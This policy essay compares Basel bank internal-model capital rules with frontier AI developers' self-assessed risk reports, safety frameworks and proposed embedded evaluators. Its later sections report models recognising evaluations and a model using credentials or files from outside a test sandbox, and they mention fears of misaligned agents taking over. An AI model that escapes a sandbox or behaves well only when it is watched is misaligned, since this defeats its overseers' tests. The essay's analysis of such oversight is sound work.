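# Bank internal models as a template for regulating AI developers' self-assessments of risk

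## How banks came to model their own risk, and what AI developers assess for themselves

In bank regulation, an internal model is a bank's own statistical model for calculating how much capital it must hold. The bank may use the model only with the approval of its supervisor, the official body that examines the bank continuously and can order it to change. Regulators first gave that permission in the 1990s, widened it in 2004 and narrowed it after the financial crisis of 2007–09. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, now assess their own risks in a way that looks similar. They test their models, judge how dangerous the models are and whether the safeguards suffice, and use that judgement to decide on release. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to build rules on these self-assessments, much as bank regulators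 built rules on banks' models. Banks have had thirty more years to find out where such an arrangement works and where it fails.

### Capital and risk weights

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, mostly deposits, and partly with its owners' money. The owners' money, plus some similar funds that can absorb losses, is the bank's capital, and it takes losses first. A bank with 100 million in loans, 92 million in deposits and 8 million in capital can write off 5 million and still repay every depositor. If it writes off 10 million, it is 2 million short, and depositors or the public deposit insurer bear that loss. Owners generally prefer to keep capital low, because the same profit on a smaller stake is a higher return and because other people bear part of the loss if the bank collapses. Regulators therefore set a minimum, called the capital requirement.

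Regulators multiply each of a bank's assets by a weight for its risk, because a capital requirement set as a share of total assets would treat a government bond and a loan to a struggling company alike. The sum of the results is the bank's risk-weighted assets. The first worldwide standard, the Basel Capital Accord of 1988 (now called Basel I), required capital of at least 8% of that sum. Every bank used the same fixed table of weights, which regulators today call a standardised approach. Bonds issued by the governments of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had a weight of 0%, loans to banks in those countries 20%, and loans to companies 100%. A bank with 100 million in each had risk-weighted assets of 0 + 20 + 100 = 120 million, and needed at least 9.6 million in capital.

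The table was easy to check but crude. A loan of 100 million required 8 million in capital whether the borrower was the soundest company or one close to bankruptcy. Since the weaker company paid more interest, a bank could raise its return on capital by lending to it instead. The rule was meant to keep banks from holding too little capital, but within each category it rewarded them for taking more risk. A blog post on the rules, *basel framework summary* (2021), reports a related complaint that a loan to even the weakest OECD bank needed less capital than a loan to the strongest company.

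### From the regulator's table to the bank's model, and part of the way back

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum in which central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, wrote the accord. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, the central bank governors of ten large economies founded the Committee at the end of 1974, after Bankhaus Herstatt failed in West Germany. Capital became its main focus in the 1980s. The Latin American debt crisis had heightened worries that the big international banks' capital was falling as their risks rose, and members also wanted to end the advantage that banks from countries with lenient rules had over their rivals. The Committee cannot legislate, so its members commit to putting its standards into their own rules, which may be stricter.

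Basel I dealt with credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. Large banks also held bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives whose prices move every day, and in 1993 the Committee proposed to cover this market risk with another scheme of its own, which sorted trading assets into set categories. In April 1995 it changed course and accepted that a bank could use its own model to calculate the capital it needed to hold against market risk. *Landmark development*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, called this decision "an important watershed in the history of banking supervision". The formal text, the Market Risk Amendment, followed in January 1996 and took effect at the end of 1997.

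These models computed value-at-risk (VaR), the trading loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a stated small share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is 10 million, it expects to lose more than 10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two to three days a year. VaR does not measure how much more the bank might lose on those days. Banks that did not want to build such a model, or could not meet the Committee's quantitative and qualitative conditions for one, used a standardised method. The 8% ratio stayed in place but, as the Bundesbank's *Basel framework* explains, it now applied to the total of credit-risk and market-risk positions. Banks that used their own models now computed part of that total themselves.

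Basel II extended the idea to lending, the larger part of most banks' business. The Committee proposed it in June 1999 and published it in June 2004, after much consultation with the banks. Under its internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank's own estimates of borrower risk feed a formula that the regulator sets. The main estimates are the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within a year, and the loss given default (LGD), the share of the loan that the bank expects to lose if that happens. Banks permitted to use this approach no longer applied the same risk weight to every company, so a loan to a sound borrower needed less capital than a loan to a weak one. The Committee wanted to reward better risk measurement with lower capital requirements. It also added two further "pillars" to this calculation. The second pillar was the supervisor's review of the bank's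 capital and internal assessment, and Pillar 3 was compulsory publication.

According to the Bank for International Settlements, banks entered the financial crisis with too much debt for their capital, too little readily available cash, and badly priced credit risk. In July 2009 the Basel Committee tightened its rules for trading books and complex securitisations, which are bundles of loans resold as securities. In December 2010 it issued Basel III, which required more and better capital and introduced a leverage ratio. This ratio sets a minimum amount of capital against all of a bank's assets regardless of risk weights, so banks cannot use internal models to lower the requirement. A revised market-risk framework followed in 2016. The final package of 2017 restricted banks' credit-risk models and added an output floor, which prevents a modelled requirement from falling below a set share of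 the standardised one.

The Committee gave two reasons for the retreat. At the peak of the crisis, investors and others "lost faith in banks' reported risk-weighted capital ratios", and the Committee's own studies found a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets. In this account of its own reforms, the Committee does not accuse banks of manipulation. Two banks can reach different figures through honest differences in data and method, or because one of them has skewed its estimates in its own favor. An investor who sees only the published ratio cannot tell which. The Committee set out to restore the ratio's credibility, but it still allows banks to use internal models within tighter limits.

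### What AI developers write about their own models

Bank regulators started with a fixed table and then let banks replace parts of it, whereas frontier AI developers wrote their own rules before any regulator had an equivalent to offer.

The basic document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and decisions. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Each framework centres on capability thresholds, which Google DeepMind calls "critical capability levels". A threshold describes something a model could do that would make it markedly more dangerous, and the developer ties safeguards or decisions to it. Two of Anthropic's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for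 Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare expert talent whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

AI developers set these thresholds themselves and also assess their own models against them. In August 2026, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its model Astra had come near the framework's "critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI placed Astra at that level the following month. Anthropic also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons between one risk report and the next. Such changes can be justified, since a threshold written two years before the evidence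 arrives may turn out to be poorly chosen. But a bank with an approved model estimates only the inputs to a formula and cannot change the formula or the 8% ratio, whereas a frontier developer controls both its estimates and the thresholds they are compared with.

Developers also judge whether they have met the goals they set themselves. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects with target dates. In February 2026 it undertook to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to match the combined achievements of participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, against its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete in October 2026, based on Anthropic's own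 comparison between its automated system and the bounties on its biological-weapons safeguards. The goal had the merit of being specific enough to fail, but Anthropic chose it, ran the comparison and declared the result.

Developers apply a framework to actual models in two kinds of report. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the developer's tests and findings on dangerous capabilities, the strength of the safeguards, the model's behavior as an agent (carrying out tasks with tools and little supervision), and its handling of harmful requests. A risk report appears periodically, covers several models, including some the developer has not released, and argues for a conclusion about the overall danger.

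Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most developed example of such a self-assessment. Its first part covers misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic describes how this could lead to catastrophe and then defends eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that its own modelling of the threat is sufficient. It then acknowledges limitations, including that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) may be more common than Anthropic believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. These are followed by a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model, and an overall rating.

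These claims express likelihoods in words. Anthropic's third claim, that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely", rests on four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and the alignment tests on the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experience with deliberately adversarial training and a review of the particular training processes used each make it "somewhat unlikely". Combining these into a stronger grade than any of them supports alone is sound if the four lines can fail only separately, but the combined grade deserves less confidence if one cause could undermine several at once, such as a model behaving well because it recognises tests.

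Most published self-assessments have fallen short of what engineers call risk modelling. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as both tracing the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. They found that developers' published estimates were largely limited to measuring capabilities, and they object that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. A test can show that a model helps a novice with a laboratory protocol, but not how many people would try to cause harm with it, how often they would succeed or how many people would die. A bank's probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD), by contrast, already measure the frequency and size of losses. Anthropic's August report partly meets the objection because it lays out pathways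 and grades their likelihood.

The developer's own staff write all these documents, and its managers make most of the decisions about them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes checks at successive stages of a model's life. OpenAI keeps models in sealed test environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff begin to use them, and adds protection against misuse before the public gets access. An internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee take part in the review. Such a process can lead a developer to hold back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026.

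Most readers of the documents, including customers, researchers, journalists and officials, see only what the developer publishes, but a few outside bodies see more. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, examined Anthropic's risk report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarised METR's verdict as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low. METR cannot make Anthropic fix the method, whereas a bank supervisor who reached the same verdict could make the bank fix its model.

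### One release, from test results to conclusion

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) shows how a developer uses tests to reach a decision.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2. Its argument against CB-2 is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the older Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. Anthropic had reached its finding for Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier "with some uncertainty", and that uncertainty carries over to the finding for Opus 5.5. Given this classification, Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as the earlier Fable models.

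The next concern is that automated AI research could let a model speed up the development of its successors beyond anyone's control. Anthropic rates Opus 5.5 at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 and reports that Opus 5.5 is still far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures also show no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Outside testers' findings were consistent with this, but the internal measures are still the main evidence because only Anthropic can observe its own pace of development.

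On misalignment, the card cites the August risk report, which rated the catastrophic risk "low". The rating had been "very low" until that summer. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after it and others disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic raised its own risk rating despite some harm to its reputation, which counts against the suspicion that developers revise their self-assessments only when it suits them. The higher rating did not stop the September releases.

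In cybersecurity, Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on every test that Anthropic reports. The company saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities, temporarily set its filters to block more than usual, and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The card also includes unfavourable results. When tested as an agent without the commercial product's extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious security requests at the lowest rate of all the models compared.

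Anthropic decided to release the model with safeguards. It compared the model with a few written thresholds, found it below some and above others, applied the corresponding protections, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. It did not combine the evidence into a single number that determined the decision. A reader can follow the reasoning but cannot repeat the assessment without the model and the test data.

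### Laws and bills that build on self-assessment

As of December 2026, several laws and one prominent bill give such documents legal weight. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the European, Californian and New York laws as they stood in January 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes the American state laws as of late November.

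- The EU AI Act, with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and developers of the riskiest models who follow the Code write their own safety framework and a report on each model.
- California's SB 53: in force; large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report safety incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act: law since December 2025, with effect from 1 January 2027; it requires similar disclosures and incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.
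- Illinois' SB 315: law; from 2028 developers need an annual independent audit of their compliance with its safeguards, the first such duty in any American state.
- The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925): a bill before the House of Representatives, which would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports nationwide.

The federal bill is the least settled item. It was introduced on 23 July, with duties that vary by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November the Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws survive, but the full text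 had still not been released ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A new Congress with Democratic majorities convenes on 3 January 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, it will have to be reintroduced.

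Under these laws, officials mostly receive the developer's conclusions. Kwon and Casper point out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require confidential summaries of risk but not the underlying test data, and that neither law provides for independent verification. In Europe, the developer decides which changes to its safety case are "material", and therefore when a new assessment is due. Illinois goes furthest by requiring audits, but a compliance audit is narrower than a check of the risk estimate itself, because a developer can follow its procedures and still be wrong about its model.

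### The common problem

In both industries the firm knows more about its risks than the regulator does, and it gains from reporting them low.

A bank can hold less capital if its model produces lower risk weights. With 100 billion in loans and an average risk weight of 50%, the bank must hold 4 billion in capital under the 8% ratio. At an average of 40%, it must hold 3.2 billion, which frees 800 million for new lending or payments to shareholders. The supervisor sees the model and the data the bank supplies but does not deal with the borrowers directly.

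A frontier developer has no capital requirement to reduce, but a finding of high risk still costs it money. The monitoring that OpenAI adopted in the summer of 2026 adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. Safeguards also turn away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has filters that block some requests about cybersecurity or biology. When they do, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The most important cost is delay, because a rival may release a comparable model within weeks.

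AI regulators also see less than bank regulators do. User complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' comparisons provide outside evidence about a model that is on sale, but not about one that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data.

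The comparison with banks understates how hard it is for AI developers to estimate risk accurately. A bank that understates its probabilities of default usually has years of default records from which it could have produced better estimates, but frontier developers often lack the equivalent. Touzet and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of historical data and to systems that emerge from an optimisation process rather than from a design that anyone can read. Test results may also mislead. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment from which a model is not supposed to break out, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the enclosure in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. Help Net Security also reports that the new model voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic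 considers its behaviour in real use harder to predict for that reason. The improvement may be due partly to better conduct and partly to recognition of the test. An official who receives a finding of low risk from a developer therefore has to allow for the possibility that the developer deliberately understated the risk, as a bank supervisor does, and also for the possibility that an honest estimate is wrong.

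## Three arrangements borrowed from finance, and the argument for copying internal models

People who propose to regulate AI "like banks" may have any of three arrangements in mind. A supervisor who doubts a bank's figures can examine the model behind them. Large banks also have government examiners working on their premises. In the American securities industry, a body funded by brokers does much of the routine policing.

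### Who judges, who overrules and who pays

Resident examiners are officials who work inside a bank for long periods and whose agency can give the bank orders. A self-regulatory body is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for the firms that fund it. The usual example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers in the United States.

| Arrangement | Who judges the risk | Who can overrule that judgement | Who pays |
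|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model | The bank, with its own data and staff | The supervisor, which can refuse the model, withdraw approval or demand more capital | The bank |
| Resident examiners | The supervisor's staff | The supervisor's leadership and the courts; a bank may appeal against an order but may not ignore it | The public authority, which often recovers the cost through compulsory fees on banks |
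| Self-regulatory body | The body's staff | For FINRA, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency | The member firms |

Large banks have both internal models and resident examiners. The bank's staff estimate defaults and losses, the supervisor's staff ask which data and assumptions produced the estimates, and the model lowers the capital requirement only if the supervisor accepts it. Internal models depend on supervision, but examiners can also supervise a bank that takes all its risk weights from the regulator's table, so an argument for bank-style supervision of AI is not enough to justify internal models. A government could place examiners in a frontier AI developer, with power to give orders, without making any legal requirement depend on the developer's own estimate of risk.

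FINRA differs from a trade association in two ways. Most brokers that deal with the public have to join it, and the SEC approves its rules and can reverse its disciplinary decisions.

### Who proposes what

Peter Wills argues for supervision in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, and defines it as a combination of information-gathering and discretion. Supervisors could read a developer's internal documents and risk assessments, sit in on meetings and interview staff at every level, without first opening a formal investigation. They could then choose how to respond, from giving informal advice to requiring a change or delaying a release. The legal basis would be a ban on certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision.

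Wills would have supervisors start gently, by collecting regular reports and spreading good safety practice from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also see the models that a developer uses only internally, which officials learn little about under present American laws. Wills prefers supervision to detailed rules mainly because governments do not yet know enough to write good ones, and supervision would let them learn before committing to rules.

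Wills concedes that supervisors may use their discretion arbitrarily or too zealously, defer to companies that pay far higher salaries, leave developers unsure how to comply, and become a target for hackers. In the abstract of his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the risks of official discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions.

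Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* ("AI companies need close supervision"), wants a new public agency to give each frontier developer a team of technically trained supervisors, who would be present from the early design of a model and could compel the company to correct faults. Hughes also wants to borrow the stress test, in which the largest American banks must show every year that they could survive a severe recession. In his account, the Federal Reserve keeps the scenarios secret so that banks cannot rehearse. An AI developer would likewise face a scenario it had not seen before, such as a system gaining control of a power grid, and would have to show that its staff could override the system or shut it down. The developer would no longer choose the questions it has to answer, as it does under present safety frameworks.

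Hughes also proposes rotating examiners. One American bank regulator limits a chief examiner to five years at the same bank, and Hughes suggests three for AI because the technology changes faster. He acknowledges that bank supervisors have sometimes identified a danger without doing anything effective about it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited banking in support of a weaker arrangement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuous access much like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. Amodei wrote that the idea "has precedent in the banking industry", where regulators' supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.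 He committed Anthropic to the arrangement immediately and called on governments to require it of other developers.

Amodei's reason for embedding evaluators is a weakness in self-assessment. Anthropic's published reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Embedded evaluators would see what the company had left out. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei's essay promises them desks, badges, company computers and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

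Six employees of METR, the non-profit that had examined Anthropic's risk report, took up this role in October. Under the terms described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

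METR therefore forms its own judgement, but Anthropic decides whether to act on it. How evaluators will be paid is less settled. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. That rules out relying on Anthropic's money but doesn't provide another source. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, lists funding among the questions that the companies and the White House have left open.

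Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026 that the industry would fund, as it would a self-regulatory body. It would resemble FINRA more closely if developers had to join and a government agency could overrule it. Without those two features, developers could leave when a rule became expensive. According to Formosa Deportiva, critics of today's voluntary arrangements compare them to asking the biggest banks to protect everyone from a financial crisis. That criticism applies equally to an industry body that nobody oversees, but much less to one overseen by an equivalent of the SEC.

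### Evaluators without powers

The strongest criticism of Amodei's comparison came from Julie Andersen Hill, a banking regulation specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, whose argument appears in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入"银行式监管"，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. Bank supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it. Amodei's evaluators can investigate and publish, but they have no legal power to stop a model's training or release. If a company chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and may ignore their conclusions, Hill thinks the result looks much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without government help.

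Hill also objects that even if evaluators gained such powers, they would lack rules on when to use them, for example to stop a release. Bank examiners work from a body of law and standards, but frontier AI has no comparable rules on what a developer must not do, where an examiner may use discretion, or what should follow a serious finding.

Deborah Raji, who studies the auditing of algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, adds that access does not make an evaluator independent. In established audit systems, auditors must meet standards of competence and conduct before they can work. She wants a body independent of the companies to decide who qualifies, what evaluators may examine and where they must report. She points out that METR hires former staff from frontier developers and that there is almost no duty to rotate. She also thinks an unfavourable finding must have consequences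 for the company, and calls an evaluation without them "audit washing".

Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and whose team tests unreleased models, accepts that evaluators have no veto. He replies that they can find risks a developer has missed and make sure the developer knows about them when it decides what to do. He does not think early access has compromised his team, because in his experience developers want to hear about problems. This is a reasonable defence of evaluation as a source of information, but it does not cover Hill's case, in which the developer hears about the problem and releases the model anyway.

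Anthropic largely accepts Hill's point. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said in September that AI companies could not run oversight on an honour code or mark their own homework, and that Anthropic wanted to work out a solution with the government. Amodei had already called in June for compulsory testing for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. He presents voluntary measures as a stopgap. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his argument that laws take time and that companies should set standards "in parallel with the regulatory route". His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists embedded evaluators among five elements of a future law, alongside requirements for risk assessment and for testing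 and auditing. That combination is closer to bank practice, in which the bank assesses its own risk and outsiders with legal backing check the assessment.

A draft bill that Anthropic shared with a few congressional offices, and that the press reported in October, shows how much power the company was then prepared to propose. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes its procedure:

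- Independent evaluators register with the Department of Commerce and periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer may pay them if the payment does not depend on the outcome.
- An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of a listed kind tells the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
- The department may then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The bill forbids any other federal body to do so.

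The listed risks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model evading its developer's control, and the expected harm must exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft partly satisfies Hill, since an evaluator's finding could lead to a suspension. It is still far from bank supervision, where officials can order changes on their own authority, over weaknesses much less serious than an imminent disaster. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, told critics that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law.

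The American government can sometimes stop a model without any such system. CNA reports that the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Hill does not claim that legal powers are enough. She acknowledges that bank supervisors failed to prevent large collapses, that critics later accused them of being too close to the banks, and that continuous supervision burdens small competitors more than large firms.

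### The argument for copying internal models

None of these objections settles whether a regulator should rely on the developer's own estimate of risk. The case for doing so has five premises:

1. The developer has the best information about the risks of its models.
2. Fixed rules fit those risks badly.
3. The regulator can check the developer's method.
4. The regulator can make the developer report truthfully.
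5. The regulator can get errors corrected in time.

The conclusion is that some legal requirements on a developer should depend on the developer's own assessment, as a bank's capital requirement depends on its approved model. The premises about information and fixed rules give a regulator a reason to want that assessment, and the other three make it safe to rely on. If any of those three is false, the regulator can still demand the developer's information and place examiners in the company, but it should not base the requirement on the developer's estimate.

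According to Clubic, Anthropic itself defends embedded evaluators by comparing the company to a large bank, which knows its own risks better than any outside observer, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. The premise that a developer knows its own risks best would be false if outsiders with similar access could judge them equally well, or if the decisive facts lay outside the company. An intelligence service, for instance, may know more than any AI company about who is trying to build a biological weapon. Even if developers do have the best information, it may not be enough. Amodei admits, according to Infobae, that they still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models.

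Wills argues that fixed rules would soon be out of date because the field changes so quickly. The banking parallel is Basel I's single risk weight for all companies. The premise would be false if a simple rule separated dangerous models from harmless ones well enough, or if lawmakers could revise the rule as fast as the models changed. Even a badly fitting rule might do less damage than a mistaken or slanted estimate. A poor fit is also not enough reason by itself to prefer the developer's estimate, since Wills would deal with it through the supervisor's discretion.

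Checking the method takes qualified staff, access to the evidence and some agreement on what a good method is, and the premise fails if any of these is missing. Christina Ho, a former member of the American board that oversees company auditors, told CNBC that auditors of AI would have to verify the system and its outputs as well as the process that produced it, and that very few people can do this now. Agreement on method may be harder to get than staff. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would decide what a report must contain and whether it is good enough. He also thinks developers have so far given evaluators less access than they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

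Truthful reporting means that the developer states nothing false and leaves out nothing important. The premise would be false if a developer gained more from hiding an unwelcome result than it could expect to lose if caught. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document, and he takes this as evidence that a company may write one document to satisfy the law and work from another. There could also be an innocent reason for having two documents, such as the law covering less than the company's own policy. Truthful reporting also depends on employees. OpenAI dismissed three in the autumn of 2026 for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were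 dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of these former employees says that OpenAI's staff are now afraid to speak to third parties, which OpenAI disputes.

To correct an error in time, someone must notice it, have the power to act, and act before serious harm occurs. The premise would be false if the disaster itself were the first clear sign of a wrong estimate, or if developers replaced their models faster than regulators could assess them. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. If he is right about the pace, a correction made at next year's assessment would be too late. The 72-hour deadline in Anthropic's draft bill would help only after an evaluator had found the danger, and the department would still have to persuade a judge.

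## Risk-sensitive rules and the work of checking them

A capital rule is risk-sensitive if the requirement rises with the risk of each asset. Basel I's rule for companies was not, because it gave them all a risk weight of 100%. Under the IRB approach, a loan of 100 million to a large company requires about 1.2 million in capital if the borrower has a 0.03% chance of defaulting within a year, and about 19 million if the chance is 20%. These amounts follow from the risk weights in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a reprint of an annex to the Basel II text. The IRB weight equals 100% only for a borrower with about a 1.3% chance of default. By this measure, Basel I required too much capital for every safer borrower and too little for every riskier one.

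The bank estimates where each borrower belongs on this scale, and the supervisor must check whether those estimates are correct. That takes far more work than checking a bank's sums against a table.

### From an estimate to a capital requirement

The Basel II formula for loans to companies gives the capital requirement, K, as a share of the loan:

K = [LGD × N( G(PD) / √(1 − R) + √(R / (1 − R)) × G(0.999) ) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

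In *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the Basel Committee derives its risk-weight formula from a simple model of default. A company defaults if the value of its assets falls too far within a year. Part of the fall comes from the general economy, which affects all borrowers at once, and part from the company's own troubles. The formula converts the borrower's chance of default in normal conditions into its chance of default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse.

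- PD is the borrower's chance of default in normal business conditions.
- LGD has to reflect a downturn, when collateral sells for less and the bank loses more of the loan.
- G converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, and N converts a position back into a probability. G(1%) is −2.33, so a company with a PD of 1% defaults if its asset value ends the year more than 2.33 standard deviations below average. G(0.999) is 3.09 and represents the very bad year.
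- R is the correlation between the company's assets and the economy. The regulator's function sets it at 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50)). It runs from 24% for the soundest companies to 12% for the weakest.
- PD × LGD is the expected loss. The formula subtracts it because banks should cover ordinary losses from interest income and provisions, and keep capital for the losses above them.
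- M is the loan's maturity in years, and b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)² adjusts for it. Longer loans need more capital because the borrower has more time to weaken.

Multiplying K by 12.5 (the inverse of 8%) and by the amount owed at default gives the risk-weighted assets. Take a loan of 100 million to a large company, with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, and compare two estimates of PD:

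| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (R) | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Chance of default in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| That chance × LGD × 100 million | 6.31 million | 4.40 million |
| Expected loss, to subtract | 0.45 million | 0.23 million |
| Multiplier for maturity | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital requirement | 7.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

Halving the PD halves the expected loss but cuts the capital requirement by only a quarter. One reason is that the regulators assume a sound company depends more on the economy than a weak one, which is more likely to fail for reasons of its own. A sound borrower's credit quality also has more room to deteriorate over the life of the loan, so its maturity multiplier is higher.

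The quarter is still worth 1.8 million to the bank, and nobody outside it can tell from this one loan which estimate was right, because under both the company would probably repay but might default. Among a thousand such loans, the bank would expect ten defaults a year at a PD of 1% and five at 0.5%, but a boom or a recession can easily move the actual number by more than five. The LGD affects the capital requirement even more directly, because the requirement is proportional to it. A bank that lowered its LGD from 45% to 36% would need a fifth less capital. Only banks on the advanced version of the IRB approach may estimate LGD themselves.

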